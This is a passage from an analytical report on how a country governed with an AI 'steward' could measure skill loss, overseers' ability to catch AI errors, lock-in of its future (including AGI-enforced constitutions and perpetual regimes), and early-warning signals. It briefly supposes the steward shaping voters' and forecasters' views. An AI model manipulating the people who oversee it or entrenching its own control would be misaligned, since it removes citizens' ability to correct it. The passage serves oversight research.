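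Strömberg and colleagues found most of the loss among the roughly 80 per cent of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast with high scores, which suggests that the AI was doing it for them. But students chose when to start using AI and reported their own use, according to The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. If some students turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school, the researchers would be attributing to AI a decline that had another cause.

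Unaided tests also need supervision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses 3.2 million learning interactions on an online maths platform. It compares word problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they couldn't. Within eleven quarters of ChatGPT's release, college students' learning time on the word problems had fallen by 27 per cent. Supervised placement tests showed no similar gap between the two kinds of problem, so students had probably not become faster at the work itself.

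Some learners seem to benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked at the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies by each of six newly trained doctors. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the three who had trained without it. The AI's frequent prompts may have taught the first group to look more carefully, since they also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each examination. But even with 6,000 patients, a five-point difference between two groups of three doctors could easily be due to chance. In the Norwegian trial, the rates of individual experienced doctors before AI ranged from 12 to 37 per cent.

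Trattner's survey of the literature includes other exceptions. One experiment on decision-making found no later loss of skill. In another, on school mathematics, unrestricted AI harmed students' later unaided work, but a version that guided them through the problems largely avoided the harm. Together, the studies suggest that AI does the most damage to skills when it replaces practice, and in the example country's hospitals the steward replaces nearly all of it.

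### Noticing that the AI is wrong

People who can do a task alone may still accept a wrong answer from a machine. Casner and colleagues tested this by secretly switching off the system that warns pilots of instrument failures and then making the altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who never checked the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who did. Pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

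Doctors make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. A test of overseers therefore has to include both correct and incorrect advice.

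These results show that people are often bad at catching a machine's errors, not that they are getting worse at it. Trattner describes a four-week study in which people used AI to check some claims and judged new ones immediately afterwards. Their accuracy on the new claims declined from week to week, but the study had no group that never used AI, so nobody can tell whether AI caused the decline.

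### From minutes to a generation

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 13 minutes. The effect might fade by the next day, or it might build up over years of daily use. We can't determine which by multiplying the six-point fall by the number of sessions in a working life.

The studies of doctors and pilots cover longer periods, but those people learned their work before AI did much of it. The Polish doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. Even the Chinese students had learned to read and do arithmetic before chatbots existed. Under a steward, it matters most what happens to people who have never worked without AI and whose teachers hardly have either. Losses could compound across a generation as teachers retire and jobs that used to provide practice disappear. Schools and hospitals could also adapt, for example by changing how they examine people, in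 which case the early studies would overstate the long-run harm. The existing evidence is a good reason to start measuring, but it isn't enough to estimate the rate of skill loss that the earlier hospital calculation had to assume.

### Skills that a country can afford to lose

People have always let machines take over skills, usually without regret. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This link could be partly because healthier people use more technology, but it doesn't support the idea that machines generally weaken the mind. A country that tried to preserve every skill would waste much of its people's time.

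This objection is right for most skills. If nobody in the example country could format a spreadsheet or translate a routine letter without AI, an outage would only be a nuisance. The skills that matter are those people need to run essential services, judge the steward and train successors.

Essential services need only some of their staff to stay able to work without AI. Suppose the country has 15,000 hospital doctors and could keep emergency care going with 3,000 who can work unaided. The other 12,000 could work with AI all the time, as long as the 3,000 were spread across the country and across specialties. The 3,000 could also work to a lower standard than the AI, because they would only have to keep patients alive until it was running again.

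Judging the steward takes different skills, and the comparison with calculators is least convincing here. Anyone who doubts a calculator can check it with a pencil or another calculator. A member of parliament who doubts the steward's budget needs someone who learned public finance independently of the steward and understands it well enough to find a hidden assumption. A country might need only a few hundred such people, but they would have to be very good.

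Training successors is the easiest need to overlook because nobody notices for years if it stops. The 3,000 doctors need teachers, and a doctor who can barely manage without AI may not be able to teach others. The country can safely let a skill lapse if it could do without the service for as long as relearning would take, and if nobody needs the skill to check the steward or to teach.

### A testing programme for the example country

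The country could set up an examining office independent of both the hospitals and the steward. Each year the office would test a random sample of doctors rather than volunteers, who would tend to be the confident ones. The tests would use simulators or recorded cases with known outcomes, so that no patient is at risk. The doctors would work under supervision with the AI switched off, and the examiners would record their speed as well as their accuracy.

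Doctors should get no advance notice, because a real failure wouldn't give them any. The office would need to arrange cover for their shifts. It could retest some of them after two weeks of practice. Doctors who had fallen from 80 to 60 per cent and were now back at 80 would need only regular refresher courses, but if they were still at 60, the country would have a much more serious problem. The office should keep individual results out of decisions about pay and promotion, or hospitals will coach people for the test.

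To detect a fall from a success rate of p₁ to p₂, the number of independent cases needed in each of the two years is

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80 to 75 per cent, n is about 1,090. Testing 1,090 doctors on one case each would be wasteful, so the office could give each doctor ten cases. Ten cases from one doctor give less information than ten from different doctors, because a good doctor tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one doctor's results is 0.1, the office needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many cases, by the same reasoning as for the dosing errors. That is about 2,070 cases, or 208 doctors.

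| Fall in success rate | Independent cases needed each year | Doctors needed, at ten cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 683 | 130 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 208 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,529 | 291 |

Testing 208 doctors for half a day each would take 104 working days, which is trivial for a workforce of 15,000. The calculation assumes that both years' cases are equally hard. If the second year's cases were slightly harder, doctors would seem to have lost skill when they hadn't. The office could guard against this by keeping some cases secret and using them in both years with different doctors.

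The average can also hide a problem that begins in the youngest age group and reaches the older groups as those people age. Suppose doctors are divided equally among four age groups, nobody's ability changes after the first test, and new doctors keep arriving with the same low success rate as today's youngest group.

| Age | Success rate now | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
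| 35–44 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 45–54 | 85% | 80% | 40% |
| 55–64 | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| All doctors | 73% | 61% | 50% |

The average is 73 per cent now, but the age profile suggests it will fall to 50 per cent in 20 years, with hardly any capable teachers under 55. Young doctors have always been less experienced, so the office should compare today's youngest group with doctors of the same age at the handover. If those doctors also scored 40 per cent and improved later, there may be nothing wrong. Detecting a five-point fall among the youngest doctors alone would require a full sample from that age group.

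Overseers need a different test. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, suggests sending them examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. In the hospitals, the office could slip wrong recommendations into doctors' ordinary work and, if a doctor approved one, block it before it reached a patient. Ten a year per doctor, or about one every five weeks, would be rare enough that doctors wouldn't be constantly on the lookout. The steward's own warnings would have to be off for those cases, as they were for the pilots. For parliament, the office could put a tenfold error in a draft pension forecast and see whether the budget committee's staff found it.

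The score also has to count false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An overseer who rejects 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 40 per cent of correct ones would catch eight errors but also reject 396 correct recommendations. An overseer who rejects 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of correct ones would catch six errors and reject about 50 correct recommendations. Which overseer is better depends on how much harm a missed error does and how long it takes to review a rejected recommendation.

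A reply to the post points out that such tests can miss institutional problems, such as staff who see an error but don't act because they fear liability. Noticing an error isn't enough, as the case of the pilots who commented on the altimeter and then followed it shows. The office should therefore record whether anyone flagged each planted error, whether anyone corrected it, and how long the correction took.

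The examiners also have to be competent without AI, because they write the cases and decide which answers are right. If the office had the steward mark the tests, it could no longer detect errors that the steward and the doctors shared. The office should therefore publish how many people in each specialty can still write and mark a test without AI.

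## Detecting lock-in while other futures are still open

A country could keep all the skills it needs to govern itself and still lose the chance to use them. In the example country, the budget committee's staff might find a planted error in the pension forecast every year, even after parliament has given up its power to reject the budget. Skill tests can't detect that loss of power, so we need separate measures for lock-in.

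### What lock-in means

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as becoming locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a real chance. Before the example country adopts a charter for its AI steward, it might plausibly be a parliamentary democracy, a federation or a dictatorship in fifty years. If only one of these is still likely the day after adoption, the charter has locked in the form of government.

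The uncertainty in this definition is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict chance events such as the weather. Ordinary people may think a question is open long after it has closed, or think it is closed when a determined campaign could reopen it.

Lock-in may hurt no one at first, because it can remove future options without changing anything in the present. The harm begins when circumstances or opinions change and the charter's policies can't. Some lock-ins might never do harm. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people may want to fix basic human rights permanently, and they admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and remains open to new arguments.

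A society can be locked in even when the people in power could change it, if they never will. The philosopher William MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that these are some of the most important cases, and that a simpler definition, which counts something as locked in only if nobody can change it, leaves them out. For example, a drill might show that parliament could take back the budget within six months, even though everyone who understood the politics knew that it would never try.

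### How AI could make a future permanent

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever, but rulers die and their successors want something else, subordinates rebel, foreign armies invade, and new technologies change what people value. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these causes of change. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

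AGI could preserve values more exactly than a written text can. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology, but an institution could put such questions to an AI system that had learned its founders' views in detail. It could also keep identical copies of the system in many places. If each of five copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, the chance that three or more are corrupt is about 1 in 100,000, so a majority vote would almost always recover the original.

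A government could then have such a system enforce a constitution. In MacAskill's account, the government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to uphold it, make the AI systems that run the army and police obey that AGI, and store copies of its weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). As newer systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check whether they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

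AI could also end the turnover of generations. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI system to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. People who could choose the values of their human or artificial successors might also pass on today's moral mistakes. It is unclear how much death has limited rulers so far. Finnveden and colleagues cite one author who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but also an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

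A regime can become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It depends on whether the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk is 10 per cent in every period, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, and it will fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never falling. The point of no return could therefore come decades before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

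### Doubts that anything lasts so long

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson objects that things which don't die still change. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often shift a great deal. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it and it gradually stops working well. He also doubts that one power would take over the world, and without a takeover, rivals would keep forcing each other to adapt.

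In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this could be humanity's most important century. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most causes of change, but perhaps not military competition. Even constant military competition might not keep the future open, since it could predictably favour the most aggressive and hard-working.

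The best reply to Hanson is that firms and nations change partly because their members leave and die, while an AI system could be checked against its original copy. But Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the others. A system that keeps learning might develop different values, and they can't show that they have ruled out every way this could happen. An institution could avoid the problem by halting philosophy and technology altogether, but only if it had no serious rivals.

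These doubts are strongest against claims that lock-in could last millions of years. A charter that nobody could change for sixty years would outlast most of the people who adopted it, and ordinary institutions already last that long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of a British law of 1846 that settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. Most of the world's railways still use the width it set.

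Hanson warns that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in might also be strong enough to cause it. An office that watches for lock-in under a steward should therefore have narrow powers, preferably with an expiry date.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The definition suggests a measurement. A panel of forecasters could list the main forms of government that the example country might have in fifty years and give each a probability. Information theory measures the uncertainty in such a list in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

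> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of future i. The effective number of futures, 2^H, is the number of equally likely futures that would give the same uncertainty.

| Forecast for five possible futures | Uncertainty (bits) | Effective number of futures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| One at 60%, the others 10% each | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| One at 90%, the others 2.5% each | 0.7 | 1.6 |
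| One at 99%, the others 0.25% each | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If the panel moved from the first row to the third within a few years, most of the uncertainty about how the country will be governed would have disappeared, and someone should investigate why.

The panel should forecast the same distance ahead each time, because forecasts for a fixed date become more certain as the date approaches, whether or not anything has been locked in. The list of futures also has to stay the same. Lumping the four unlikely futures together as "other" would cut the measured uncertainty from 0.7 bits to 0.5 without changing anyone's opinion. The panel should publish individual forecasts as well as the average. If half its members were certain of democracy and half were certain of dictatorship, the average forecast would have a full bit of uncertainty, although every member thought the future was fixed.

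The number also doesn't show which future is likely. A 90 per cent chance of democracy scores the same as a 90 per cent chance of dictatorship, and five equally likely varieties of dictatorship score 2.3 bits. No one can check a fifty-year forecast in time to learn from it. Forecasters can build a record on questions about next year, but those who do well on them may not be accurate over fifty years.

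A more serious difficulty is that, by definition, lock-in has already happened once a well-informed observer's uncertainty has collapsed. A panel that noticed only then would be too late to prevent it, even if nobody suffered for another thirty years. To get earlier notice, the panel could also answer this question each year: if 60 per cent of voters wanted to repeal the steward's charter ten years from now, how likely is it that they would succeed within five years? If the answer fell from 90 to 70 to 50 per cent, the panel would have a warning while repeal was still possible. The question would also let the panel distinguish a charter that people keep because they like it from one they can't escape.

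Even this question fails if the steward can influence what voters want, because 60 per cent may then never want repeal. The steward could also influence the forecasters if they got most of their information from it.

### When an AI learns from the people who trust it

Nobody has to intend such influence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how a group could become permanently confident of something false because its members trust an AI that learns from them. In their model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. It could be the long-run cost of the example country's pensions. The process repeats four steps:

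1. Each person makes a new, imperfect observation and adds it to their own evidence.
2. The AI collects everyone's stated beliefs and gives each one a weight, λ₁.
3. Each person combines their own evidence with the AI's answer, which they give a weight of λ₂.
4. The AI collects the updated beliefs, which now include its own earlier answer.

A weight of 1 means accepting the stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it as a tenth as much evidence. The mistake happens in step 3, where people treat the AI as an independent source although its answer already reflects their beliefs. If someone's first observation was too high, the AI's answer partly matches it, so they become more confident and pass that extra confidence back to the AI, which counts the same evidence twice, and then again on the next round.

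We can follow the confidence around the loop. The AI takes in the people's total confidence multiplied by λ₁ and returns it to each of N − 1 people multiplied by λ₂. A round trip therefore multiplies the total by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the echo grows if

> (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With N = 101 there are 100 people, so the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 0.01, which two equal weights reach at 0.1 each. If both are 0.09, each round trip multiplies the echo by 0.81, leaving 12 per cent of it after ten trips. If both are 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and after ten trips the echo is nearly seven times as large. Above the threshold, new observations add up at a steady rate while the echo grows exponentially, so the earliest evidence eventually outweighs everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will then never reach the truth.

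The proof doesn't show how wrong the group will be. If people's observations are independent and unbiased, as the model assumes, the permanent answer averages many of them and could be quite accurate. The greater danger is that the truth changes. If pensions became much more expensive after the group had settled on its answer, the new evidence would hardly change that answer.

It is also unclear whether real societies are above the threshold. The formula seems to require almost no trust in a country of ten million, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a poll of five million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averages people's beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking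 and anything the AI learns from sources other than people, both of which could weaken the loop.

### What simulations and chat logs show

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model played 100 people with differing opinions on each of four controversial topics, such as whether population decline would be good for the young. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported back. On all four topics, the group converged on an extreme position, near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people received no new evidence, and because one model played everybody, its own tendencies may explain some of the agreement.

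For evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

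Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both groups. They then looked for sudden bends in the trend on the dates when a new version replaced an old one, because most other influences change smoothly. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three dates they could test. On other measures, the evidence for the last date was weak, and one measure showed the opposite effect. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

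Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. A new version may attract different questions for reasons unrelated to feedback. The messages also show what people asked about, which is only a rough guide to what they believed.

### Diversity as a warning sign

Diversity is still an attractive measure because individual results can improve while it falls. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research in which readers rated stories written with ideas from a language model as more creative individually but more alike as a set. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that nobody has yet studied the complete loop, in which people's increasingly similar work trains the next generation of models.

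Later research on the models themselves is more encouraging. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models to write about 155 topics, grouped the resulting 70 million claims by meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims. Diversity had risen substantially over three years. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 web pages from a Google search, and larger models tended to be less diverse than smaller ones. Letting models consult web pages increased diversity, though more for some countries than others. These results describe what people could read, but a population could still become more uniform if everyone chose the same few answers.

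A fall in diversity can be partly temporary. In the mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), the diversity of people's language drops below its eventual level within about five rounds, then partly recovers. It settles at about a third of its starting value when everyone uses the same model, but fully personalised models preserve almost all of it. The mix of people and AI may also affect diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that mixed people and AI kept a better balance.

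Personalisation has a cost of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what they used to think. If conditions change steadily, people's values trail behind by

> lag = (1/w) × (1 + α/r) steps

where w is how quickly people learn from their surroundings, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and r is how quickly it updates its picture of the person. With the authors' default values (w = 0.05, α = r = 0.1), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. If the assistant learned five times as fast, the lag would be 24.

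At α = 0.5 and the default learning speed, the lag is 120 steps, but people use their assistants just as much as before. This is because use in the model depends only on how well an assistant matches its owner, and the two fall behind together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The model assumes that each situation has one best set of values, which many people would dispute, and nobody has fitted it to data. Still, it gives a good reason not to treat heavy use of a steward, or satisfaction with it, as evidence that people's values are free to change.

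Measuring the feedback could give earlier notice than waiting for views to converge. Researchers could estimate λ₂ by showing randomly chosen groups different AI answers and recording how far each group's views moved. Qiu and colleagues suggest running this kind of trial with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. To estimate λ₁, researchers would need developers to disclose how much new human data changes each version. A related measure is the share of a system's preference data that comes from people's own choices. In the model of product recommendations in *LLM Biases* (2026), that share determines how diverse the recommendations are in the long run, because agents trained on earlier recommendations tend to repeat them.

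### AI's share of the economy, culture and law

Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures of whether people are losing influence, and the website *Tracking AI Influence* already collects some indicators of this kind. Such measures would be useful early signs, but each can be misleading.

One early indicator is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. It would probably rise long before a government stopped depending on its citizens' taxes. But when a doctor and an AI system treat a patient together, there is no obvious way to divide the value between them. In the example country, it would be easier to track how much of the state's revenue still comes from taxes on wages.

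Spending by unsupervised AI systems is easier to count because every payment leaves a record, but it is hard to decide what counts as supervision. An official who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and most auditors would probably classify those payments as unsupervised.

Kulveit and colleagues would also measure how much widely consumed culture is made by people rather than AI. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. If so, cultural measures would give the longest warning. But the paper's evidence comes from the effects of social media, and Qiu and colleagues note that reviews of research on online echo chambers have reached no firm conclusion. It is also hard to classify a song that a person and an AI wrote together. And people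 can produce more culture while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches more people than before, although they remain marginal in the states where they live.

The complexity of legislation is meant to indicate whether people can still understand their laws. A computer can easily measure sentence length and count cross-references, but tax codes were hard to read long before AI, so a high score doesn't show that AI is the cause. A low score can also mislead, because a law that just said "The steward sets all taxes" would count as simple even though nobody could tell from it what they would owe. A better test would ask members of parliament, before they vote on a bill, to predict what it will do in a dozen specific cases. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly treats a declining ability to predict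 a system's behaviour as a sign of lost control.

That post also makes the main objection to all these figures, which is that using AI is different from losing influence. If AI writes all of a company's code, the programmers may simply be getting more of what they want. *Human empowerment in an AI society* argues that handing over tasks disempowers people only under bad conditions, such as dependency, manipulation or opacity. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A country could have little influence over its steward this year but an excellent chance of regaining it, or have a lot of influence now and be likely to lose it for good.

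Figures for how much people use AI need to be paired with figures for how much it influences them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to measuring influence by studying conversations with AI assistants. It found cases in which an assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and the user appeared to follow them word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

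For a government, the best measure may be whether votes still change policy. Suppose that before the handover, a new government with different priorities typically moved 6 per cent of spending within two years, and that under the steward the figure is 1 per cent. Analysts could compare the parties' manifestos to check whether the figure fell because the parties now agree with each other. This evidence accumulates slowly when elections are four years apart, so analysts could also record what happens each time parliament amends one of the steward's proposals.

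### If people resist

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that each loss of influence leads to the next and that nobody fights back. Past technologies provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because Europe, China and the United States regulate AI differently. Extrapolating today's measures in a straight line would miss such turning points.

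This is a good argument against treating lock-in as inevitable, but a weaker one against watching for it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He also expects people who depend on AI for their living to defend it, which would make reversal harder. People resist harms they notice, such as losing a job, but they may not resist a loss of options that leaves everyone richer until it is too late.

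The critique does affect how to interpret the measures, because publishing them may change what happens. Jedlička cites the classic example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. A forecast that voters had only a 50 per cent chance of repealing the charter might persuade them to give up, or it might prompt the campaign that repeals it. If the figure then recovered, the forecast would seem wrong even though it had been useful.

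### Which measures to watch first

Nobody has watched an AI system lock in a country's future, so the lead times in this ranking are judgements. Measures of influence rank above measures of use, and measures rank higher if they could change while people can still respond.

| Rank | Measure | Lead time | Ease of measurement | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast chance that voters could repeal the charter if they wanted to | Years, if it falls gradually | Moderate; needs an independent panel | Moderate |
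| 2 | Effect of votes on policy | Short, since some control has already gone | Moderate; elections are rare | Fairly low |
| 3 | Strength of the feedback between people's views and the AI's | Possibly years | Hard; needs trials and developers' data | Moderate |
| 4 | Unsupervised AI spending | Probably long | Easy, once supervision has a definition | High |
| 5 | Diversity of people's views | Unknown; may dip and recover | Moderate | High |
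| 6 | AI's share of GDP | Probably long | Hard | High |
| 7 | Share of culture made by people | Unknown; possibly the longest | Hard | High |
| 8 | Complexity of law | Unknown | Easy | Very high |

Unsupervised spending is too ambiguous a sign to justify taking powers away from a steward, but it is easy enough to check every month. A sudden rise could prompt the forecasting panel to meet early. Its members should write down their own forecasts before they consult the steward or each other, because a panel that had adopted the steward's view of the future would report low uncertainty whether or not the future was fixed.

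## Reading slower recovery from shocks as a warning

Skill tests, counts of spare transformers and forecasts of lock-in help only if somebody has already guessed which part of society is in danger. Ecologists have looked for a warning sign that doesn't require that guess. Their main candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system near certain tipping points takes longer to recover from small shocks. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, trace the idea to the physics of magnets. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed it as a general warning sign for systems as different as lakes, climates and financial markets.

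A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves quickly into a different state, often one that is hard to leave. A clear lake that receives too much fertiliser can suddenly turn murky, and it may not clear again until the fertiliser falls far below the level that turned it murky.

### Why recovery slows

Suppose hospitals in the example country usually have a certain number of patients waiting, and let x be today's excess over that number. Extra shifts clear a share c of the excess each day. But patients get sicker while they wait, which creates new work equal to a share g of the excess. The share left the next day is φ = 1 − c + g, and random events add some noise, ε:

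> x(tomorrow) = φ × x(today) + ε

If extra shifts clear 60 per cent of the excess and waiting adds 10 per cent, φ is 0.5. If the steward cuts the on-call staff until extra shifts clear only 20 per cent, φ rises to 0.9. If they clear only 10 per cent, φ reaches 1 and an excess never shrinks. If they clear less than that, every excess grows by itself and the hospitals have tipped. The average number of patients waiting can stay the same until φ reaches 1, so an administrator who watched only the average would get no warning.

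A disturbance has halved after n days if φⁿ = 1/2, so its half-life is

> n = ln(1/2) / ln φ

The variance of x follows from the same equation. Each day's variance is φ² times the previous day's plus the variance of the noise, σ². Once it has settled, V = φ²V + σ², which gives

> V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

| φ | Half-life (days) | Variance compared with φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
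| 0.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 38 |

Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes disturbances last over six times as long and multiplies the variance by about four, even though the shocks are no bigger.

Analysts can estimate φ without knowing c or g, because it equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one day's deviation and the next day's. Its value depends on the time between measurements, so a φ of 0.9 for daily measurements becomes 0.48 for weekly ones. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, therefore prefer the return rate α, which doesn't depend on how often analysts measure. It is defined by φ = e^(−αδ), where δ is the time between measurements.

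### From a record to a warning

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, demonstrate the usual procedure on a simulated population. They increased grazing on it over 1,000 time steps, and it collapsed at about step 970. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect evenly spaced measurements from before the suspected transition.
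2. Subtract the trend and any seasonal pattern, since a slow drift also makes neighbouring values resemble each other.
3. Slide a window along the record and calculate the autocorrelation and variance inside it each time. Dakos and colleagues used a window of 485 points, half the record.
4. Test whether the results rise, usually with Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower, so it runs from −1 to 1.
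5. Repeat everything with other windows and other ways of removing the trend, and compare the result with artificial records that have no approaching collapse.

The autocorrelation in the simulation rose almost without interruption (τ = 0.94). The comparison with artificial records (Dakos and colleagues used 1,000) is essential because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so their autocorrelations can drift upwards together by chance. That drift would look like strong evidence in a standard significance test.

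Few real records are as long as the simulated one. An estimate of φ from n measurements has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n). When analysts compare two separate windows, a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 reaches two standard errors if each window has about 126 measurements. Each window would therefore last four months with daily data, nearly two and a half years with weekly data, and 126 years with yearly death rates. Measuring more often helps only if the system also recovers quickly, since a system that needs months to recover will go through few recoveries in a year.

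Ashwin and colleagues also describe how to estimate when a system will reach a tipping point. Near a fold, the most commonly assumed kind, α² falls to zero in a straight line. Suppose the hospitals were approaching a fold, with a daily φ of 0.5 at the handover and 0.7 four years later. A straight line through the two values of α² would reach zero in year 5.4, leaving less than a year and a half to respond. But with 126 measurements, the true second φ could plausibly be 0.6 or 0.8, which would move the date to year 8.8 or year 4.5. Ashwin and colleagues warn that even an excellent fit over a long period doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue.

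### Lakes and beehives

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. However, the change was already under way by then, and the researchers knew its cause.

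Ordinary monitoring has produced much weaker results. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) studied plankton records from nine lakes, including 44 series that preceded an abrupt shift and 242 that did not. Even with the data processing that worked best on the lakes that shifted, most indicators did no better than chance. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those based on one, and a machine-learning model did poorly. One reason may be that only four of the 18 plankton communities (two per lake) seemed to have passed a tipping point of the kind the theory describes.

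Even a system suited to this method can give unreliable signals. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates under favourable assumptions.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three questions that earlier work often ran together:

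- Can the system tip in a way that slows its recovery?
- Can anyone detect the slowing in the measurements available?
- Does the signal predict which systems will collapse?

In all three mathematical models analysed, a honey bee colony recovers more slowly from shocks as the death rate of its foraging bees approaches a critical value. In theory, this slowdown could serve as a warning, but it may be detected too late. Mites and viruses can destroy a colony within one or two years, while in simulations the signal took about 1,600 days to become statistically significant, and one-year records showed no lasting signal.

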